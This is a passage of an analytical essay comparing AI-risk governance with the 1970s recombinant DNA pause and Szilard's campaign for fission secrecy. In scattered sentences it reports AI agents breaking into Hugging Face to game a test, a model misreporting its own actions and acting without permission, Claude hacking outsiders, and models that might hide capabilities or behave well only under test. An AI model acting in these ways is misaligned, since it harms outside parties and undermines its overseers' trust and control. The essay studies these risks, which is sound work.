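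The physicists also disagreed about the odds. Leo Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means people may die of it. Fermi and Rabi drew opposite conclusions from the same estimate, so agreeing on a probability would not have settled what to do.

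Of the cases compared here, AGI in 2008 posed the least clear danger. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could describe possible outcomes, such as a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator or improves itself beyond anyone's control, but they could not say what kind of program would do this, on what computer or after which experiment. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford that July, the organisers asked participants for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. But the participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and few AI researchers had considered the question.

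The scores do not predict which work stopped. The biologists halted some experiments when the hazard was clear in only two of the four senses. The danger from the bomb in late 1945 was clearer than the danger in any other column, yet the United States went on making bombs and the Soviet Union hurried to build its own. In 1939 Szilard sought government support for uranium research because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

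A clearer danger encourages people to stop work when they fear an accident in their own laboratories, but it can make them work faster when they fear a weapon in somebody else's hands. AI raises both fears, so a clearer danger would not necessarily have made a halt easier, which weakens the argument that the lack of one was the main obstacle.

### Why the writers expected the danger to stay unclear

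The AI-risk writers gave several reasons, besides AI being at an early stage, why its danger was unclear and might stay unclear until it was too late.

The danger was unclear partly because nobody had an accepted theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky compared AI research with building bridges. An engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because she chooses a design she understands and adds a safety margin. She does not have to predict how a random heap of steel would behave. Alchemists also made promises, but they could not explain why their recipes should turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would combine algorithms that worked without understanding the whole system, then trust it to be friendly without being able to explain why it should be. He thought ignorance was not fatal in itself if the builders knew they were ignorant.

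Yudkowsky's example of alchemy was the belief of some early researchers that a layered neural network, trained by a method called backpropagation, would be intelligent. Developers built today's most capable systems that way, so he was wrong to treat the belief as wishful thinking. But they still understand only part of what happens inside those systems, which is what he feared.

Another reason was that a dangerous system might look harmless until it became capable. The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one while it was weak. Yudkowsky had made the broader point that if the danger lies in intelligence, the usual signs of danger may be missing. An observer of early humans would have seen soft animals without claws or armour, and nothing to suggest that they would one day build tanks.

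AI's record of failed forecasts also made warnings hard to believe. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Most people concluded from such failures that AI was hard. Yudkowsky agreed, but he noted that building a star is hard too, and astronomers have no reputation for promising to build one. He thought the failures showed how easily people wrongly believe they understand AI. On this reading, the failed forecasts show that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, not that it was far away, and such uncertainty makes a halt harder to organise.

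Finally, the scenarios sounded like fiction. Yudkowsky thought films such as *The Matrix* misled people by giving machines human emotions. But sounding like fiction does not always weaken a warning. Grace reports frequent claims that the 1971 film *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly escaped microbe, increased public fear of recombinant DNA. People already knew that germs could kill, but they had no comparable experience to make the robots in films plausible.

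The failed forecasts and the resemblance to fiction were always likely to matter less once capable machines existed. The lack of understanding and the possibility that a dangerous system could seem harmless are more serious, because better performance does not remove these problems and may make them worse.

### The biologists also called their dangers speculative

Asilomar is a strong counterexample to the claim that people will not stop work over an unclear danger. The biologists described their own concerns as speculative or hypothetical, and many thought the feared harm was very improbable. Berg told Grace that his committee members believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. Baltimore had used the same reasoning when he advised Berg not to do the SV40 experiment.

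Janet Mertz, whose project it was, went further. She decided that she did not want to be responsible even if the chance of danger was one in 10³⁰, and she had the atomic bomb in mind. If the accident would have killed a million people, odds like those amount to an expected loss of

10⁻³⁰ × 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁴ lives,

which is too small to justify giving up anything. Mertz was plainly not weighing costs against benefits. She did not want to be the person who created "a monster that killed a million people". A sense of personal responsibility can therefore stop work when the estimated probability cannot, at least if the person can see which act would make her responsible.

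The best reply on behalf of the AI-risk writers is that the biologists were vague only about how likely harm was. They knew which experiments worried them, had already planned some of them, and owned the equipment. Baltimore told Grace that the people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg later wrote that they had put off other issues until they became "imminent and estimable".

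The biologists also chose to act on only some of the dangers people imagined. Before the conference, biologists exchanged letters about bacteria that might digest the fibre in people's diets and cause bowel disease, and about nitrogen-fixing genes that might upset natural chemical cycles. Richard Roblin, who worked with Berg on the 1974 letter, recalled an argument for being stricter where knowledge gave grounds for concern. Biologists had reasonable expectations about what a tumour virus might do inside a bacterium, but none about unknown stretches of DNA. This helps explain why the letter asked colleagues to defer work with tumour viruses but only to be careful with ordinary animal DNA. The signatories also kept the list short partly so that other biologists would accept it.

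This reply is a sound objection to halting AGI work in 2008. The 1974 letter asked scientists to defer two types of experiment, and nobody in 2008 knew which AI experiments an equivalent letter should name. A request to stop everything that might contribute to AGI would have covered much of computer science, and few people would have given that up when nobody could say when the danger would arrive.

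But the reply also weakens the original premise. The biologists had a list of experiments and an early opportunity to do them. They had neither an agreed probability of harm nor an accident, so a halt does not require those. AI researchers could gain both a list and an opportunity as AGI came closer, and might then be able to name the dangerous work. The AI-risk writers therefore needed the stronger claim that no useful warning would come before the first dangerous system, which nobody could test in 2008.

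### What experts had come to accept by 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent neural network researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building some of the most capable systems. In 2009, by contrast, a panel of leading AI researchers was sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

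The signatories changed who was raising the alarm, but they did much less to clarify the hazard, because the sentence they signed contains no scenario, date or probability. This helped people with very different fears to sign it, but it also meant they had not agreed on anything to stop. The biologists' letter had been much more specific about experiments and had claimed a much smaller danger.

AI researchers did not agree on the danger, either. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the fear of extinction. Later that year AI Impacts, a research project in California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more.

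The much smaller group in Oxford had also given a median of 5% in 2008. The questions differed, and most respondents had no method for arriving at a number, so the match may be a coincidence. But the new estimate came from professional AI researchers rather than from people already worried about catastrophes. Many of these experts agreed that the probability was not negligible, though they did not agree on a figure. Berg's committee had reached roughly the same point in 1974.

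### What is clear in late 2026, and to whom

By 2026 companies were describing some of the dangers in concrete terms. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic described what might happen if AI developers or governments relied heavily on AI models, for example to write critical code. The models might use their access to plant security flaws or manipulate decisions, either because they had dangerous goals or because they made innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. Outsiders have begun to look for the same problem. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study of the risk that agents inside companies might go rogue. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants.

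Like the SV40 scenario, these scenarios have named actors, machines and steps, but they are much less specific about how a planted security flaw would lead to the extinction the 2023 signatories feared.

The danger is also nearer. An intelligence explosion would require AI to do AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Crossing that threshold does not mean an intelligence explosion has begun, but Yudkowsky had no such warning to cite in 2008.

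Probability remains the least settled of the four. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those with goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized their review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. If the method is in doubt, the rating is weaker evidence of the actual risk than it seems.

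Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. They also gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. A low rating applies only to particular models, and any reassurance based on weak capabilities stops applying as models improve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations close to what the AI-risk writers had predicted. It acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look harmless for the reason the Singularity Institute gave in 2010.

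A rating of "low" does not contradict much higher estimates of the risk from AI. Anthropic and METR were judging particular models from the summer of 2026, whereas the senior Anthropic researcher whose view CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* was speaking about AI in general. Berg could similarly think that a test tube of hybrid DNA was safe and still worry about the next experiment.

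Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, but there have been smaller incidents. Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He also describes a dispute over incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, hacked outsiders. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed a faulty set-up and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but it then backed away from the letter. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #192* that people testing defences had carried out most of the important recent hacks, so there had been no major damage.

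The AI-risk writers thought a warning would never come. Small incidents could provide one, but only if people agree on what caused them. The same event can look like the result of a bad configuration, which calls for better engineering, or of a model with its own aims, which might be a reason to stop. The biologists would have had less trouble, since a laboratory worker falling ill with a hybrid virus would have shown that the danger was real.

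The hazard is clearest to people inside the companies. In *DW11's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, DW11 (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. Biologists were similarly split between those who saw a danger and those whose work was at stake. Robert Pollack, who made the first telephone call to Berg, admitted that he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique. The AI employees have more to lose than he did, so their letter is stronger evidence that they believe the danger is real.

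Outsiders have much less evidence for judging the danger from AI. Berg and his colleagues published their concerns in a journal, where any competent biologist could judge them. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers at both organisations who had seen it were very uncertain about it.

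The hazard from AI is now clear enough to justify a limited halt by the standard biologists applied in 1974. Many of the people doing the work accept that the hazard is real, can describe ways it might happen, and can name automated AI research as the work to slow down. They cannot agree on how likely it is, but the biologists could not agree on the likelihood of their hazard either. The hazard is not clear enough to justify a permanent ban on AGI, which would require governments and the public to give up far more on evidence they mostly cannot see.

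## Was there a group of experts who could bind the whole field?

Experts who accept that a danger is real may still be unable to stop other researchers from continuing their work. In 1974 eleven biologists asked their colleagues to defer some experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. The AI-risk writers saw no group that could get AGI researchers to comply in the same way. Whether they were right depends on why the biologists complied, since some of the reasons are much easier to reproduce than others.

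### Why biologists complied

Money does not explain the pause itself. Nobody enforced it, and NIH attached conditions to its grants only after Asilomar.

The standing of the signatories mattered more. Grace quotes Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, saying that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Three of Asilomar's five organisers won Nobel Prizes, starting with Baltimore in the year of the conference. The National Academy of Sciences and the journals helped to spread the request. Scientific publishing also helped to verify compliance, because an academic biologist who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get credit for the result.

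The field was small enough that two people who ran working groups for the conference could gather information about the risks by writing to acquaintances. The number of laboratories that could splice DNA grew from a few in 1971 to many by 1974. Grace notes that leading scientists became much more worried once less skilled colleagues could use the technique, so the leading scientists acted just as they were losing their natural control over it.

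Pressure from colleagues could be unpleasant. Boyer later called the conference a nightmare, and Cohen said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so. If Cohen was right, the overwhelming votes at Asilomar exaggerate how far biologists agreed. Agreement was also easier because almost all the guests were molecular biologists. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, counts only one bioethicist at the conference.

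A common rule had an advantage over individual caution because biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed this. The 1974 letter named types of experiment. If it had left each laboratory to judge its own work, it might have stopped very little.

NIH made its funding conditional on following the 1976 guidelines, and some private funders did the same, so almost every academic biologist had to comply. According to Grace, companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Many people had expected companies to ignore the guidelines.

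The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a 2003 book about threats to civilisation, thought that biologists could reach a voluntary consensus in the 1970s partly because their field was small. He expected consensus to be much harder later, with more scientists and fiercer competition, intensified by commercial pressure. The companies' good record is consistent with his view, because they accepted safety rules that let them continue, which is easier than giving up a product while a rival develops it. Berg believed that people lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products.

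### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Physicists had tried to bind their own field 35 years earlier. Leo Szilard worried about a nuclear chain reaction when most of his colleagues still thought it impossible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Senior British physicists disliked secrecy on principle and thought, correctly at the time, that his scheme for a chain reaction would not work.

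News of nuclear fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, so Szilard wanted to keep any measurement of that number secret. He proposed this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to make the measurement. He suggested that physicists might have to withhold publication, and promised to cable if those in New York agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy.

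No cable came for weeks, so Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi still opposed secrecy, but he met Szilard and Edward Teller, accepted that he was in the minority, and asked the journal to delay publication.

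Szilard and his friends then put together most of a workable system in about two weeks. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back, and the editor of the *Physical Review* helped. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Only the French had not yet agreed, and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who knew Halban, cabled them at the end of March.

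Joliot-Curie's group refused within days to join the pact against publishing. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. The French might also lose funding for the nuclear power they hoped to develop if others published first. They expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway, and they had read an American news report that wrongly said the Washington group had already announced their discovery.

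One refusal ended the plan. Columbia released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* published a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

### What the American system of 1940 achieved

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans largely continued. In April 1940, when Szilard pressed a US government committee to act, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

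Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. The kind he had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs.

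In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley who had not seen the connection with bombs published the first step towards plutonium. Their article brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Academy of Sciences committee to write to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before publication. His group cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few people, promising eventual publication with the original date to protect the authors' claims to priority. Within weeks the group controlled everything American physicists published on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

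Withholding results may have mattered a great deal. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though Germany's project had other problems. But the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

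The plan of 1939 failed when the French published, but the system of 1940 lasted until the government absorbed it into wartime secrecy. In 1946 the government made control of atomic information a matter of law, and by then physicists could no longer decide for themselves what to publish. *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a book that got its authors into trouble that year, although they maintained that any physicist could have worked out its contents from published sources.

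The physicists restricted only what they published. They continued the research, and Szilard wanted the government to fund more of it. Their success is therefore weak evidence that experts can halt a field. It also came only when France was falling and the need to keep results from Germany had become obvious.

### Six attempts at self-governance

Loke (2021), in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for more cases like these during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the worst outcomes AI might bring. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and scored them on whether private actors led, whether the danger fell on third parties, and whether the effort concerned a technology. Six cases seemed similar enough to AI and had enough information to study. They were Szilard's campaign, Asilomar, and efforts by biology journals, synthetic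 biologists, manufacturers of synthetic DNA and the nanotechnology industry.

Szilard's campaign and Asilomar were the most successful, and five factors seemed to help:

- The risk was prominent, as it was for physicists once the war had begun.
- Scientists or companies expected the government to step in if they did nothing. This was true of Asilomar but not of Szilard's campaign.
- The field was small. Four companies, for example, controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA.
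- Gatekeepers gave their support. These could be journals or large customers, such as the drug companies that pressed DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.
- Some eminent scientists supported the effort, even if others objected.

The DNA manufacturers are the closest commercial parallel to AI companies, but screening orders is a modest request that didn't require any of them to stop making DNA.

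Loke warns that the scores are subjective, that most of the cases come from biotechnology, and that the causes are hard to separate. The selection is also a problem because somebody made an attempt in all six cases, so we can learn little from them about what makes people try. To learn that, we would need cases where a similar danger arose and nobody organised anything.

### Why AGI seemed to have no such group

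The AI-risk writers seldom discussed this condition directly, but their other arguments imply four reasons for thinking that AGI did not meet it.

Nobody had a list of AI projects. Each of the many independent powers Bostrom described could shelter developers, and a group that wanted secrecy did not have to publish. Developers also needed no licence or special laboratory. A biologist who wanted to splice DNA needed cultures, enzymes and usually a university, but Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently insightful programmer could build AI without the largest computers.

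Private money could pay for AI research, so no funder had the power that NIH had over biologists. The Singularity Institute itself, a small charity funded by donations, hoped to help build a Friendly AI and needed nobody's permission to do so.

Most leading AI researchers were unconcerned, including most of a panel that met in 2009. As late as 2015, Grace observed that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, whereas eminent biologists had organised both the pause and Asilomar. The people warning about AI were in much the same position as Szilard in early 1939. They were outsiders asking a profession to give something up when its members had little reason to think their leaders agreed.

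These were good reasons in 2008, but some were more lasting than others. Researchers could change their minds, and not knowing how many groups could build AGI did not mean there were many. Loke made the related point that the AI community as a whole might be too big to govern itself, while the groups trying to build AGI might not be.

### A few companies and a letter

By late 2026 the leading projects are no longer unknown. A few companies build the most capable systems, and their senior scientists have signed an open letter by AI employees expressing a common concern. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a founder of Google DeepMind, and two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

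These signatories are as eminent as the biologists of 1974, but their request is very different. The biologists asked colleagues to stop and promised to do so themselves. The AI employees asked for government help, explaining that every company was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Most of them also lack the biologists' freedom to act. Berg could postpone an experiment in his own laboratory, but an employee who objects to a training run can usually only argue or resign.

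Loke's five factors show how much has changed since 2008, and what is still missing.

| Factor | Biologists, 1974–75 | Physicists, 1940 | AGI, 2008 | Leading AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, especially to their own staff |
| Expected government action | Yes | No | No | Partly; Amodei has outlined a law |
| Small field | Yes | Yes | Nobody knew | Few leaders, but a very large field |
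| Helpful gatekeepers | Journals, then NIH | Journals | None | No journal or funder with similar power |
| Eminent supporters | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |

### What happens when one company waits

AI companies restrained themselves several times in 2026. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a test.

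In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to act without permission. The decision kept a product off the market but did not halt development. OpenAI turned to making future, more capable models safer and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

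Anthropic's decision of 30 November came closer to delaying the work itself. Amodei announced that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

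The training delay probably gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6% of the six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. He thought the model behind this figure was slightly too low. The 14-day wait could matter more if the company repeated it with every new model. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that it would then delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates share most of their assumptions, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

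Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so waiting did not obviously hurt the company. This is some evidence against the idea that competition makes any delay harmful, but we can infer little from it about how investors would treat a delay long enough for a rival to overtake Anthropic.

Amodei does not expect one company's restraint to be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because other companies want the same recruits and customers. Anthropic tells new hires to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. This resembles the pressure that biologists put on one another, and it may work for practices that help a company recruit. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Amodei says that a White House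 accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But a company can let evaluators in without falling behind, while a decision to stop work is harder for others to imitate. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The companies may also find it legally difficult to agree among themselves. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Berg faced no such obstacle when he invited six colleagues to a meeting. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Critics of Asilomar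 had made a similar complaint about biologists writing their own rules.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company has slowed down. An academic who broke the 1974 pause had to publish to benefit, but an AI company can use a new model internally for months without telling anyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has also said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

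The AI-risk writers were therefore wrong to expect that nobody could identify the people who mattered, but right that no group of experts could bind the field by itself. Even if every leading company agreed to stop, the agreement would be safe only until the next group caught up, unless that group joined or somebody stopped it.

Berg's history suggests that a company that waits alone may not stop others from going ahead. His decision to postpone his experiment was well known, yet other biologists put hybrid DNA into bacteria less than two years later and stopped only after the joint letter. His restraint did make that letter more credible, because he had already accepted the restraint he was asking of others. Anthropic's delay could help a later agreement in the same way, if AI develops slowly enough to leave time for one.

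## What happened when AI researchers held their own Asilomar meetings?

AI researchers have met twice at Asilomar to discuss the long-term effects of their work, but they did not ask anyone to stop work either time. In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, brought together a panel there that came away largely reassured. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, invited a more worried group, which agreed on a list of principles.

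### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up the panel in 2008, when he was AAAI's president, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics, but none of the AI-risk writers. AAAI lists 19 attendees at the meeting on 21 and 22 February. AAAI had asked the panel to respond to fears about losing control of machines and to consider whether research guidelines, or policies constraining autonomous systems, would be useful, so the panel was free to recommend restraint.

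The members talked by email and telephone for several months before they met. They worked in three subgroups:

- **Pace, concerns and control**, under David McAllester, examined popular hopes and fears about the long term, including an intelligence explosion.
- **Shorter-term challenges**, under Milind Tambe, looked at privacy, at how people and machines could work together, and at the prospect of criminals or hostile governments using malware that learns about its victims.
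- **Ethical and legal issues**, under David Waltz, asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected harm, and what would follow from machines that appear to have feelings.

That August, the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), which described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The control subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the report does not give that explanation. The report recommends more research on predicting and verifying what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". It proposes no limits on AI research. AAAI's web page on the study links to the chairs' report and some slides,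 but not to a final report.

The word "overall" leaves out some disagreement. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that examined loss of control, saw more danger than the report describes. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, quotes a newspaper article in which he called it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves, and described the result as an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also thought the early stages of AGI would be safe and would give people time to experiment with ways of making it friendly.

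### Why they went to Asilomar

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and wanted to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975.

However, they said the resemblance ended there. The biologists had met during a moratorium and urgently needed to deal with a new ability to alter genes. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers often found the pace disappointing. Some panelists thought that if anyone felt urgency, it was non-experts who had been reading about the singularity.

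This was a reasonable account of AI in 2009, but it based the panel's calm on the pace of progress, which soon changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

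### Alarmed headlines and unimpressed critics

The press made the panel sound much more anxious than its report did. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article of 25 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference*, based on that article, reported that the scientists had debated limits on research and hoped for guidelines like the biologists'. They may well have discussed limits, since AAAI had asked them to think about guidelines, but the chairs' report a few weeks later recommended none.

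Gizmodo also quoted Mitchell, who had arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting left him more worried and keener to speak out, but mostly about privacy, because companies and others were collecting vast amounts of data on people's lives.

Yudkowsky was unimpressed for the opposite reason. In an online exchange in late 2009, he said he had no evidence that the panel had done more than trade snap judgments on a subject outside its members' field. He wanted experts to show their reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson, who often debated him, replied that Yudkowsky had not put his own case into standard academic papers or asked the panelists for theirs. Both complaints are partly fair. The report states a conclusion without an argument, so it gives outsiders little reason to change their minds. But Yudkowsky was asking the panel to answer a case he had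 made mostly in blog posts, apart from his 2008 chapter.

According to a listener's notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), an online discussion of one of their debates, Hanson later cited the report against Yudkowsky as a warning against alarmism. The listener suspected that the panel had been protecting the field's funding. That is speculation, but Horvitz did worry about what alarm might do to research. In a 2014 memo he asked how anxiety about losing control of machines might "lead to a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He listed a slowdown among the possible harms, although Berg and his colleagues had used a pause to deal with a possible hazard.

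Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a different objection. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) accepted that people might keep control of their machines, but asked which people would have that control. He expected the owners of intelligent machines to cause mass unemployment, invade privacy and support dictators with robot armies, and he wanted regulations, treaties and a public debate. The panel's reassurance about control does not address his objection, because a machine that obeys its owner perfectly can still harm everyone else.

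The panel led to more study. Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme, with a new group of experts reporting every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that raised the worry about a shutdown, suggests 18 topics, from privacy to the philosophy of mind. One is loss of control, and another is delay in putting useful AI to work. Horvitz thought this delay was causing deaths and would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised.

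### Twenty-three principles

By the second meeting, in 2017, the people who worried about catastrophe were taking part. Bostrom, Kurzweil and Elon Musk spoke, as did Martin Rees, despite his doubts about voluntary consensus among scientists. Rees and the other founders of CSER, a Cambridge centre on existential risk, all took part, and CSER (2017) called the resulting principles a major outcome. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, gives the dates as 5 to 8 January and puts attendance at more than 100.

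The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had any shared vision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they condensed opinions from existing reports into a list of principles, sent it to the guests before the conference, and revised it heavily in response to their feedback. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new list and sometimes produced several rival versions of one principle. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only the 23 that at least 90% supported.

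Several of the 23 bear on restraint. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) includes these:

| Principle | What it asks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5, race avoidance | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | How rivals would check on one another |
| 18, AI arms race | Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Races in any other kind of AI |
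| 19, capability caution | People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | What to do if the limits are high |
| 21, risks | Planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of a risk | Who estimates the impact |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly need strict safety and control measures | What counts as strict, and who decides |
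| 23, common good | Superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization" | Whether anyone should build it yet |

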